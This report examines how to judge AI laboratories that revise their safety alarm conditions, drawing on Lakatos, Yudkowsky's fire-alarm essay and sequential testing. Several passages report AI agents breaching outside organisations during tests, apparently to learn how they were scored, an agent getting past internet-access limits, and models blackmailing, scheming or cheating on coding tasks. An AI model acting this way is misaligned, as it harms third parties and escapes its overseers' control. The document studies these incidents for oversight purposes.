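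In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing, a related effect they called the "anthropic shadow". In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas denies that such unobservable histories bias estimates made from the historical record. This dispute is about how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the past, so the point about reputations does not depend on it. Public trust drifts towards people who dismiss alarms, because those who raise false alarms lose credibility, while nobody would be left to discredit those who wrongly dismissed a warning of a catastrophe with no survivors.

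Hindsight is therefore a more reliable check on the alarmed researchers than on the laboratory. If the researchers are wrong, years of uneventful progress will gradually show it, but if the laboratory is wrong about a danger of this kind, only smaller accidents beforehand, if there are any, can show it in time.

### The dispute over a fire alarm

In the October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the best-known early writers on the danger of advanced AI, argued that no clear warning would come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care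 responded only 10 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He predicted that no sign of AGI short of AGI itself would have that effect, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable".

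Part of his case is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Later readers see clear signs of what was coming because they know which events turned out to matter, which people at the time did not. Experts had much the same feeling that a breakthrough was decades away whether it was or not.

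Yudkowsky also explained why honest people so often withdraw an alarm condition after a machine has met it. People do not know in advance which tasks demand real intelligence, and the first impressive tasks AI accomplishes will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some had thought that a computer beating the world chess champion would be a sign that AGI was approaching. When IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, he thought, people mostly learned that chess was easier than it looked. He took the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but admitted that nobody could be sure what it meant without watching a thousand Earths go through the same events.

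If he is right, a test that a model passes early is more likely than most to be a poor one, so the imaginary laboratory's complaint about its test has some merit even before anyone reads the records. But the same reasoning would excuse withdrawing every test, including the last one. We therefore also need to ask how the machine passed and whether its method would work elsewhere, as Yudkowsky did with Go.

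His readers had objections. One, who expected AGI later than he did, accepted that a secret project might be close to success but thought he gave too little weight to the lack of visible progress, which is weak evidence that there is no progress. Another pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they did drills at school, so drills might work even for an unclear signal. A third compared the wait to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the 1 appears, so anyone who waits for it to shorten will still be waiting when the 1 comes up. But the player knows all along that each roll has a one-in-twenty chance of being a 1, and can use that to decide whether to keep playing.

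Yudkowsky demanded a lot of an alarm when he required a sign that everyone agrees on. A fire alarm works because people settled beforehand what to do when it rings, without debating how often it has been right. An alarm condition tied to a specific protective step could do the same for AI, and the companies' if-then commitments, most of which came after his essay, are attempts at this. Their value as alarms depends on other people's confidence that the company will act. If a company can revise the condition after meeting it, its rivals and the public know this and have less reason to expect it to act.

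### Checkpoints on the way

Some critics expect plenty of warning. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni compared certain advances to canaries in a coal mine, and argued that several of them would come well before human-level AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* answers that his argument depends on ample time between these advances and the arrival of AGI. If other experts are right that there would be little time, people should worry much sooner.

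A broader version of the argument holds that people can intervene at many points. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it from articles and interviews in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In this version, a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) could destroy humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and failed to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker put the argument briefly when he advised people worried about a doomsday computer not to build one.

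Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence are of little use, because it could earn money on the markets, persuade people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the checkpoint before its arrival more promising, but they doubt its assumptions that people will recognise what they are about to build and will cooperate to stop it. New abilities have surprised developers, and when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no laboratory joined.

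The objection to the later checkpoints is strong in large part because it assumes a system that outdoes people at planning, persuasion and hacking, which by definition will be hard to stop. Systems more capable than today's but short of that level may be able to do serious damage while people can still switch them off, and these would provide the evidence the official needs.

People might not use that evidence. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) include a ban on research among the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. They have also suggested that accidents could win support for a ban, and that safety work may weaken that support by preventing small accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that it is ethically doubtful to let people be harmed to get a warning. They add that a useful accident would have to be serious enough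 to move people but not too serious to recover from. If a malfunction killed a few people, those who profit from AI could call it a technical fault that engineers can fix. The first serious accident may also be one from which humanity cannot recover.

### The breaches of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

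Hindsight about the Hugging Face attack came quickly. The company responsible had a first account within ten days, and METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, less than seven weeks after the attack. But the earliest of the Anthropic breaches took at least three months to come to light, which is most of a four-month doubling period.

Developers who tested agents had relied on the auxiliary assumption that the test environment would contain the agents, and the breaches showed that in these cases it did not. The breaches did not confirm the imaginary researchers' January prediction, which was about a model trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. If the researchers claimed the breaches as the sign they had predicted, they would be revising their condition again.

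People still disagreed about the wider meaning of what happened, much as Yudkowsky, and Sterri and Skjelbred, had expected. The word "misconfigured" suggests a fault that engineers can fix. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A reader can take that as reassurance that the agents meant no harm or as proof that agents will attack strangers for a score, and both readings fit what happened.

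People did use the checkpoint, but briefly and mostly one company at a time. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. No laboratory had paused in response to the letter in 2023. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, the news agency ANI reported (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. By the end of the month six technology companies had signed an accord on safety controls with President Trump, who vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce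 it.

When OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, it implied that its strengthened safeguards were good enough to continue. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The second incident was much less serious than the first, but it provided evidence against the company's implied assurance within twenty-three days.

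OpenAI then acted on another warning when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If the model is never released, nobody will find out whether releasing it would have done harm.

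## Provisional verdicts that carry a date

A dated verdict records the day it was made, the evidence on record, the judge's degree of confidence, what would overturn the verdict and when the judge will review it. An official who had written down in August 2026 how far she trusted OpenAI's new safeguards, and why, could have corrected herself after the incident of 20 September.

The official who reads the imaginary laboratory's October policy could write a provisional verdict like this. On 31 October, after reading the January policy, the score of twelve, the four suspect records and the new policy, she thinks it 31 per cent likely that the laboratory is evading its own condition. She would abandon her view that the revision is probably honest if a rerun with the answers out of reach produced a score of ten or more. She will review the verdict on 31 January, whether or not the laboratory has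 done the rerun.

Because the verdict is dated and lists its evidence, critics can't fairly blame her later for not knowing something that came out in December, and she can't claim that she knew it all along. By writing 31 per cent instead of "probably", she gives others something to check. Her condition for overturning the verdict serves the same purpose as the laboratory's alarm condition, and if she rewrites it in January, others can judge the revision. She also has to look again on the review date, which neither she nor the laboratory picked to suit the news.

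### Right at the time and right in the end

A verdict can be justified by the evidence available at the time and still turn out wrong, as Urbach's verdict on the IQ programmes may have been. A careless judge can also be right by luck, so one outcome is weak evidence of a verdict's quality. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain has not made a mistake if it rains, but her method is poor if it rains on sixty of the hundred days for which she gave that figure. We can check the official's verdicts in the same way once she has made enough of them, but only if she attached a figure to each.

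For Lakatos, being scientific was a matter of degree, and the degree could change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that we can seldom say more against a programme than that it looks unhealthy "right now" and that its prospects of recovery are poor. The first claim describes a record, and the second is a forecast. If the laboratory's last three explanations have all failed, that remains true even if the fourth succeeds, but a success would count against a forecast that the fourth will probably fail too. Lakatos wanted the record made public and was wary of forecasts. The official needs a forecast to decide how much to rely on the laboratory's next explanation, so she should state it separately from the record.

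### Philosophers who allow a verdict to change

Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes "stagnant" as a neutral verdict between progressive and degenerating. He mainly has fundamental physics in mind, where theorists have moved far ahead of feasible experiments. A stagnant programme meets four conditions. It has gone so long without confirmed predictions that its own researchers see a problem. It has no promising rival. The obstacle is a limit on experiments or human ability, rather than a false theory or a badly posed problem. The subject is too important to abandon.

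The alarmed researchers might claim this status, since nobody may yet know how to build a test that a capable model cannot recognise. But to show that they meet the condition about the obstacle, they would have to assume that models are hiding their intentions, which is the point in dispute. If models have nothing to hide, the researchers are working on a problem that does not exist, not facing a limit of their instruments. Branahl also counts financial support and a new generation of researchers as signs that a subject is important, but a rich laboratory would have both even if its explanations were bad.

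Branahl thinks each field has some period after which a lack of success becomes a sign of crisis, but he declines to give figures. He conservatively suggests the remaining lifetime of the people who formulated the theory. He also warns that fixing the period in advance can amount to asking scientists to know the solution before they have found it. An official with ten months to judge cannot wait a lifetime, but she can use the idea that "undecided" is a proper verdict with its own conditions.

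The American psychologist Paul Meehl wrote in 1990, in a passage that *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) reproduces, that it is not rational to go to great trouble to repair a theory unless it has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record, and shows no clear symptoms of degeneration. He offered this as friendly advice, not as a rule. His reason, according to *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, is that a theory with strong successes may well have a core close to the truth. This is harder on new theories than Lakatos's approach, which was meant to protect young programmes. In October the laboratory's policy has produced no successful predictions, so Meehl would give it little leeway.

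Meehl also argued in *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992) that philosophers should find out which advice works by sampling episodes from the history of science at random and analysing them statistically, as insurers do with accidents. He complained that followers of Feyerabend like to dredge up Prout's hypothesis, which is dramatic because it is atypical. We could use a random sample to estimate how often failing programmes recover, which Lakatos's cases do not show.

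Others have already applied Lakatos's standards beyond scientific theories. Dunleavy (2022), in *Progressive and degenerative journals*, uses them to appraise scholarly journals. But Dunleavy, Branahl and Meehl were not writing about AI alarms, and the statisticians whose methods appear below wrote about munitions, medicine and quality control. This report extends their work to revised alarm conditions, an application none of them proposed.

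### Keeping a running score

The simplest way to produce a dated verdict is to keep a public list of revisions. Each entry gives the revision's prediction, the date by which it should come true, and the person who will decide whether it has.

| Revision | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October: the model copied answers | With the answers out of reach, it completes fewer than ten of twenty tasks | January | It completes thirteen |
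| January: the tasks were too easy | On harder tasks, it completes fewer than ten of twenty | April | It completes eleven |
| April: the graders were too lenient | New graders reject at least half of its passes | July | They reject one in eleven |

Anyone can read this list without knowing mathematics. By July the laboratory has made three predictions, and none has come true. The list concerns the laboratory's explanations, not the danger. The thirteen passes in January are direct evidence that the model can do the research, and the official can take them seriously before she has finished judging the laboratory.

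The list alone doesn't show how bad three failures are, because that depends on how often such predictions come true in healthy and degenerating series. Suppose that 60 per cent come true in a healthy series and 20 per cent in a degenerating one. These figures are invented, but research like Meehl's could supply real ones. Three predictions would then all fail about 6 per cent of the time in a healthy series and 51 per cent of the time in a degenerating one, which makes three failures eight times as likely in a degenerating series. An honest laboratory with poor ideas would do as badly as an evasive one, so the score is not evidence about motives unless there are other grounds for linking the two.

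### Updating the odds on fixed days

A Bayesian judge turns the score into a probability. A failed prediction is twice as likely in a degenerating series as in a progressive one (80 per cent against 40), so each failure doubles the odds that the series is degenerating. A successful prediction is a third as likely (20 per cent against 60), so each success cuts those odds to a third.

If the official takes her 31 per cent as the starting probability that the series is degenerating, it rises to 47 per cent in January, 64 per cent in April and 78 per cent in July. In January she withdraws her October verdict without yet replacing it with the opposite one. By July, a critic who began at 50 per cent reaches 89 per cent, and a defender of the laboratory who began at 10 per cent reaches 47 per cent. The three will disagree about the verdict, but each has multiplied their starting odds by eight, so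 the official can publish that ratio beside her own figure and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

A ratio of eight is equally strong evidence whether she calculates it once or every week. The fixed days are there because a judge who may announce her odds whenever she likes will be tempted to do so just after a result that favours her side. If she has to announce them at the end of each quarter, readers also see the quarters in which the odds moved the other way.

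### A test with its error rates chosen in advance

The Bayesian method gives the official no rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to compare weapons without firing more rounds than necessary. In his sequential probability ratio test, the tester fixes two error rates before seeing any results, recalculates the ratio after each result, and stops when it crosses either of two limits.

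Let α be the chance of condemning a healthy series and β the chance of clearing a degenerating one. The tester condemns the series when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and clears it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Between these limits, the tester records the verdict as "undecided" and waits for the next result.

With α at 5 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the upper limit is 0.9/0.05, or 18, and the lower is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. Consecutive failures give ratios of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so it takes five in a row to pass the upper limit and condemn the series. Consecutive successes give ratios of 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27, so three in a row clear it. With α at 20 per cent, the upper limit drops to 4.5, and three consecutive failures are enough to condemn the series.

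Ordinary significance tests do not account for this kind of repeated checking. Someone who applies a 5 per cent test after every new result will eventually reject even a healthy series. Under Wald's limits, if the series is healthy, the chance that the ratio ever reaches twenty is at most one in twenty, however often the tester checks.

This property has made the test useful in medicine. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, American researchers chose it to monitor vaccines because they check the data every week. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, ran it on the records of 23,020 heart-bypass operations in Massachusetts, with the same two error rates of 5 and 10 per cent. They set it to signal when the odds of a patient dying within thirty days were at least twice what doctors would expect. It found all five cases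 in which the state had judged a hospital's yearly death rate too high, and raised one false alarm. The state's first public report on the worst hospital had come out two to two and three-quarter years after the operations. The researchers used old records, so a live system might not do as well.

### What certainty costs in lead time

If the laboratory makes one testable prediction a quarter, three straight failures take nine months and five take fifteen. The six-month difference matters for a danger that is still growing. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, it nearly triples in that time. With the figures used earlier, the official had about ten and a half months to judge. The looser rule of three failures would let her condemn the series the following July, with a few weeks left, but the stricter rule of five would make her wait until the January after that,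 when her time would have run out.

Fifteen months is only the minimum. The average is considerably longer, because a degenerating series will sometimes predict correctly and each success resets the count.

| | 5 per cent rule | 20 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio needed to condemn | 18 | 4.5 |
| Shortest time to condemn | 15 months | 9 months |
| Average time to decide on a degenerating series | about 26 months | about 14 months |
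| Actual chance of condemning a healthy series | about 4 per cent | about 14 per cent |

The actual error rates are lower than the chosen ones because the ratio moves in jumps and overshoots the limit. After three failures, for instance, the ratio is 8, while the looser rule requires only 4.5.

The official cannot save time by finding a better rule. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test to choose between two definite hypotheses. To decide sooner, she has to accept more errors, get results faster, or get more informative results.

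Getting results faster helps most. Under the strict rule, the official has a 72 per cent chance of condemning a degenerating series within ten months if the laboratory makes a prediction every month, but no chance if it makes one every quarter. Whether the rule works in time therefore depends on how often the laboratory has to make predictions, and a regulator or other outsider might be able to influence that.

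Predictions are more informative when healthy and degenerating series fulfil them at very different rates. If a healthy series got 80 per cent right instead of 60, three straight failures would satisfy the strict rule. If the healthy rate stayed at 60 per cent but a degenerating series got 40 per cent right instead of 20, eight straight failures would be needed, which takes two years. The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* lists test lengths for many such pairs at the same error rates. When the higher rate is the true one, distinguishing a fault rate of 0.5 per cent from 10 per cent takes 11 observations on average, and distinguishing 0.5 per cent from 1 per cent takes 1,222.

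A long record of success can also make the ratio slow to respond to later failures. If the laboratory's first six predictions come true, the ratio stands at 1/729. If its explanations then start to fail, an official who carried that ratio forward would need fourteen straight failures, or three and a half years, to reach 18. Meehl would see the early successes as money in the bank, a reason to keep trusting the explanations through some failures. But a laboratory's explanations can go bad when its circumstances change, for example when a rival catches up, and success with weaker models is a doubtful guide to stronger ones.

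Quality inspectors use a variant that never lets the ratio fall below one, so five straight failures are always enough to raise an alarm. The drawback is that they will eventually get a false alarm on any series they watch for long enough, so they ask how many results will usually come in before one occurs. That trade-off seems better for AI, where lead time is short.

### Who chooses the error rates

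One objection is that the error rates are conventions. Nothing in the evidence makes 5 per cent correct, and an official who wants to condemn the laboratory can choose 20. But she has to choose before the results come in and then apply the same rate to a laboratory she likes. Readers who would have chosen a different rate can check the published ratio against their own limit.

Matheny and colleagues recommend basing the choice on how much people want to avoid missing a real problem and how much it costs to look into each signal. They would deliberately make an early-warning system over-sensitive, like a screening test. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that hospitals in England receive monthly alerts about high death rates, and that staff assess each alert before sending it out. One of these alerts, soon after the system began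 in 2007, was critical in starting the investigation that exposed severe failings at Stafford Hospital. If condemning a series only means that someone will look into it, a 14 per cent chance of bothering an honest laboratory does little harm.

It would be harmful if the verdict itself halted the laboratory's work. Also, even with an error rate of 5 per cent, far more than 5 per cent of condemnations can be wrong if degenerating series are rare. Suppose that only one series in ten is degenerating. About three-quarters of the series that the official condemns under the strict rule will be degenerating, but under the looser rule only 43 per cent will be, so more than half of her condemnations will be wrong. She has to know roughly how common degenerating series are before she can tell how reliable her verdicts are, and she may have no good way to find out.

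The assumed success rates are a more serious weakness than the error rates. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's test to the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them over more than two decades. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on whom he was compared with. Shipman was arrested in 1998, so these choices determined whether the alarm would have been timely or nearly useless.

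The vaccine researchers met a related problem when they tested their system on whooping-cough vaccines. It suggested that the older type carried less risk of seizures than the newer one, which contradicted earlier studies. They found that recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, probably because clinics had begun to collect more data. AI laboratories are still learning to detect cheating, so a prediction that cheating will be rare may fail only because staff have become better at finding it. No choice of α protects the official from that kind of mistake, so she has to look at the records behind the score.

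### Easy predictions

A laboratory that knows the official is scoring its predictions can predict things that are nearly certain, such as that its next model will outperform its last. If each of these successes counted as much as a success in the rerun, ten of them would clear almost anyone.

Statisticians who monitor surgeons deal with a similar problem, because a surgeon can improve his figures by operating only on healthy patients. Matheny and colleagues adjust for each patient's risk, so a surgeon gains almost nothing by choosing easy cases. In a system set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 2 per cent risk adds 0.97 to the hospital's score, while the death of a patient with a 50 per cent risk adds only 0.42. The score falls by 0.03 if the low-risk patient survives and by 0.58 if the high-risk patient does.

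The official can treat predictions the same way. Suppose a prediction would come true 98 per cent of the time in a healthy series and 95 per cent in a degenerating one. If it comes true, she multiplies the ratio by 0.97, which barely changes it. If it fails, she multiplies by 2.5. A laboratory that makes only safe predictions will hardly improve its score and risks damaging it.

The adjustment is also fair to bold predictions. A daring programme might get one in ten right where a degenerating one gets one in a hundred. One success would cut the ratio to a tenth, while each failure would raise it by only 10 per cent. But the ratio would take thirty-one straight failures to reach 18, which for an early warning amounts to waiting for hindsight. The official should therefore ask for predictions that are likely to come true if the laboratory is right and unlikely to if it is wrong.

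Someone still has to estimate how hard each prediction is, and the laboratory knows much more about its own models than the official does. It could run the test in private and then "predict" the result. Cheating this way would be harder if an outside tester wrote the tasks after the laboratory made its prediction, but the laboratory could still try similar tasks beforehand.

### Too few predictions to score

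The official has few policy revisions to judge, but one revision can yield several predictions for her to score. If the laboratory is right that its model copied the answers, the model should do worse when it can't reach them, its passes should be concentrated on the tasks whose answers were in the file, and an older model given the same file should also pass some of those tasks. She could test all three predictions within a month.

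However, Wald's arithmetic assumes that the results are independent. If the three predictions share a mistaken assumption about which file the model could read, they may all fail for the same reason. She would then multiply the ratio by eight when she should multiply it by little more than two. Pooling several companies' records gives her more predictions, but the verdict then applies to the whole industry, and an honest laboratory could be judged badly because of its rivals' excuses.

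If she has only one failed prediction, she can report only that the odds have doubled. This may not justify any protective step, and the sequential test would leave her undecided, which can last a long time. Under the strict rule, there is a 22 per cent chance that she will still be undecided about a degenerating series after ten predictions, or two and a half years at one a quarter. Statisticians often cut such tests off after a fixed number of results. She could stop hers on the date when lead time runs out and report the ratio as it stands. She would then have a verdict on time, but the error rates she chose at the outset would no longer hold exactly.

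She could also lower the limit as the date approaches. Some clinical trials require very strong evidence at the first look and less at later ones, so that an early fluke doesn't end the trial. A limit of 18 in the first six months and 4.5 after that would protect a laboratory at the start and still allow a verdict in July. She would have to announce the schedule in October, because lowering the limit later out of impatience would mean revising her own criterion.

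### Reviews that never take place

A laboratory can also put off the rerun. It might say in January that the new tasks are not ready, and in April that the staff are busy with a release. Each delay may be reasonable, which again raises Feyerabend's question of why the laboratory should not wait a little longer. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in the softer parts of psychology are neither refuted nor corroborated but fade away as people lose interest. A verdict with no review date would probably fade in the same way.

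A stopping rule can penalize delay. The official announces in October that she will count any prediction as failed if its result is not in by the due date. A laboratory that does nothing will then reach a ratio of 32 in fifteen months, the same as one whose predictions all turn out false. She should allow an exception for delays that the laboratory could not have caused, such as a fire, and ask someone outside the laboratory to rule on it. Branahl's distinction between limits outside a programme and faults within it would help that person decide.

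This rule treats missing results as bad ones, which is unfair to a careful laboratory that is short of staff. The unfairness seems acceptable, since the laboratory set its own deadline and is still scaling. The rule also binds the alarmed researchers. If they say in October that disguised tests will catch behaviour that open tests miss, and they have run no disguised test by the due date, their prediction also counts as failed, unless the laboratory has refused them access to the model.

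Under this rule, a laboratory could still withdraw its policy in June, publish a different one under a new title and claim a clean record. Leslie Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, notes that Lakatos admitted that people can reconstruct a programme's hard core only with hindsight, and calls for clear rules against arbitrary selection. The official can reduce this problem by deciding in October what would count as the same series, for instance any policy that lets the laboratory go on scaling after a model passes its test. A determined laboratory might still write a policy that falls outside her definition.

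She also cannot make anyone accept her verdict. The laboratory can dispute the success rates, the independence of the results or her ruling on a late test, and by the Duhem-Quine thesis it can always find something to dispute. But for each objection it now has to name an item that she published in advance, and she can ask what it predicts if the objection is right, and by when.

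## Verdicts already passed on AI claims and thresholds

People have judged claims about AI for years, usually without giving a figure or a review date. But their essays and policies are dated, and most of their evidence is public, so we can check whether their verdicts have held up. Anthropic has the longest record, having revised its main safety policy eight times since 2023 and published its reasons each time. Two disputes among essayists are simpler and show what to look for.

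### A charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, answered critics who had told them their work would destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours, and that once they are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce a taste for ice cream.

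Barnett and colleagues argued that a theory about current training methods should predict something about current models, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory did not. They did not ask for evidence about a superintelligence that nobody has built. In the chapter with the main argument, they found a dialogue between two aliens, a story about an invented AI company and practically no research. They also wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had neither foreseen language models nor predicted that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, and had then declared each surprise compatible with their views. They called the result "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact", which in Lakatos's terms is a degenerating one.

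A reader of the book could check part of this by looking for an observation that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept as evidence against them. The accusation about their past is harder to check, because it requires a dated comparison of their old and new statements, which the essay lacks. Barnett and colleagues could not tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares were reinterpreting old claims or whether the claims had always been vague, and thought it made no difference. But it does matter, because a claim that was later reinterpreted was once definite and may have failed, while a claim that was always vague could not have failed.

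In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents that they think fit their theory better than the view that AIs are easy to make nice, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they count in favour of human-like motives. They add that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone, though the theory would most naturally predict such plots. But this counts against the theory only if the theory predicts something, so they cannot also claim that it predicts nothing.

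They probably mean that the theory has a definite form, which the evidence contradicts, and a safer form that its defenders fall back on. In the safer form, a model's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. The suspicion fits the facts, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The imaginary researchers' October reply has the same weakness.

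When the essay reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that the dangerous behaviour may not show, or may be trivially easy to correct, until systems are very capable, so its absence today is weak evidence. The reader also complained that when researchers bring out such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. This complaint is fair, because a critic who demands evidence and then discounts every demonstration has made their own view unfalsifiable. Another reader thought the talk of alien preferences was a distraction, because a human with that much power would be dangerous too. If Yudkowsky and Soares adopted this argument, they would save their conclusion by giving up the part of the theory under attack, and would still have predicted nothing about present models.

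The two sides differ most over whether engineers can learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get one try, because they can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone and then need those ideas to work on an AI strong enough to do it. Barnett and colleagues answer that there will be a long stage in between, when AIs are hard to shut down but can't take over the world, as Microsoft is now, and that people will correct them during it. Their evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding problems and patching them. This claim can be tested, because if it is right, failures that developers have patched should stay rare as models improve.

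The record since then is mixed. Barnett and colleagues expected future problems to resemble existing ones, such as reward hacking, in which a model pursues its score by unintended means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find out how their test was scored, fit that description, though they harmed an outside company and not just a test result. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, as Barnett and colleagues would have expected, but in September another agent got past the limits on its internet access. Neither side had written down how frequent or serious it expected such incidents to be, so neither can claim them as a success. The charge that the book names no test of its thesis still stands, at least until its authors point to one. The claim that developers can patch their way to safety looks less secure than it did in 2025, but it is still undecided.

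### The ARC-AGI tests

Verdicts that rest on benchmark scores go out of date faster. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure it. People solve nearly all of them, while the best models of 2019 scored around 5 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 per cent in late 2024. Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, and models needed about a year to come close to human scores. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is interactive, so a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment, set itself goals and plan.

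gus1365199 judged this series progressive, on the ground that the designers build each test around a new set of abilities and settle in advance what success would look like. A degenerating critic, by contrast, only adds another reason why AI is not intelligent. When the essay appeared, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since published much higher scores in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

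| When | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 per cent |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 per cent |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7 per cent |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 per cent |

A harness is the software that runs a model and manages what information it retains from step to step. The foundation treats the Standard score as the comparable one, since the other harness uses features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as saturating the test. Whether a machine has matched people on ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether the harness counts as part of the model. Either answer is an auxiliary assumption, much like the scoring rule behind METR's estimate for Sol.

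The essay's figures were out of date within months, but its verdict did not rest on them, because gus1365199 expected each summit to be a false one. Readers could have seen a different weakness in the verdict at once. The designers choose tasks that people find easy and current models fail, so a low score at launch is close to guaranteed and, under Zahar's rule, earns the series little credit. They would earn more by predicting what a model that passes could do outside the test.

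The series also shows how little warning a benchmark can give. Models took five years to reach 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and about a year to approach human scores on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 they went from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in about half a year. Anyone who had set 60 per cent as an alarm condition in March would have needed protective steps ready by September.

The LessWrong argument that shifting definitions of AGI mark a degenerating programme has held up less well. Its writer took the fall in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, to about 1 per cent, as confirmation that current systems only recombine what they have learned, but models later approached human scores on ARC-AGI-2. Definitions were clearly shifting at the time and still are, but that was never enough to show a degenerating programme, since people who define AGI differently need not share a hard core.

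### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of alarm conditions that the company wrote for itself. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter protections for each higher level. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements. Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

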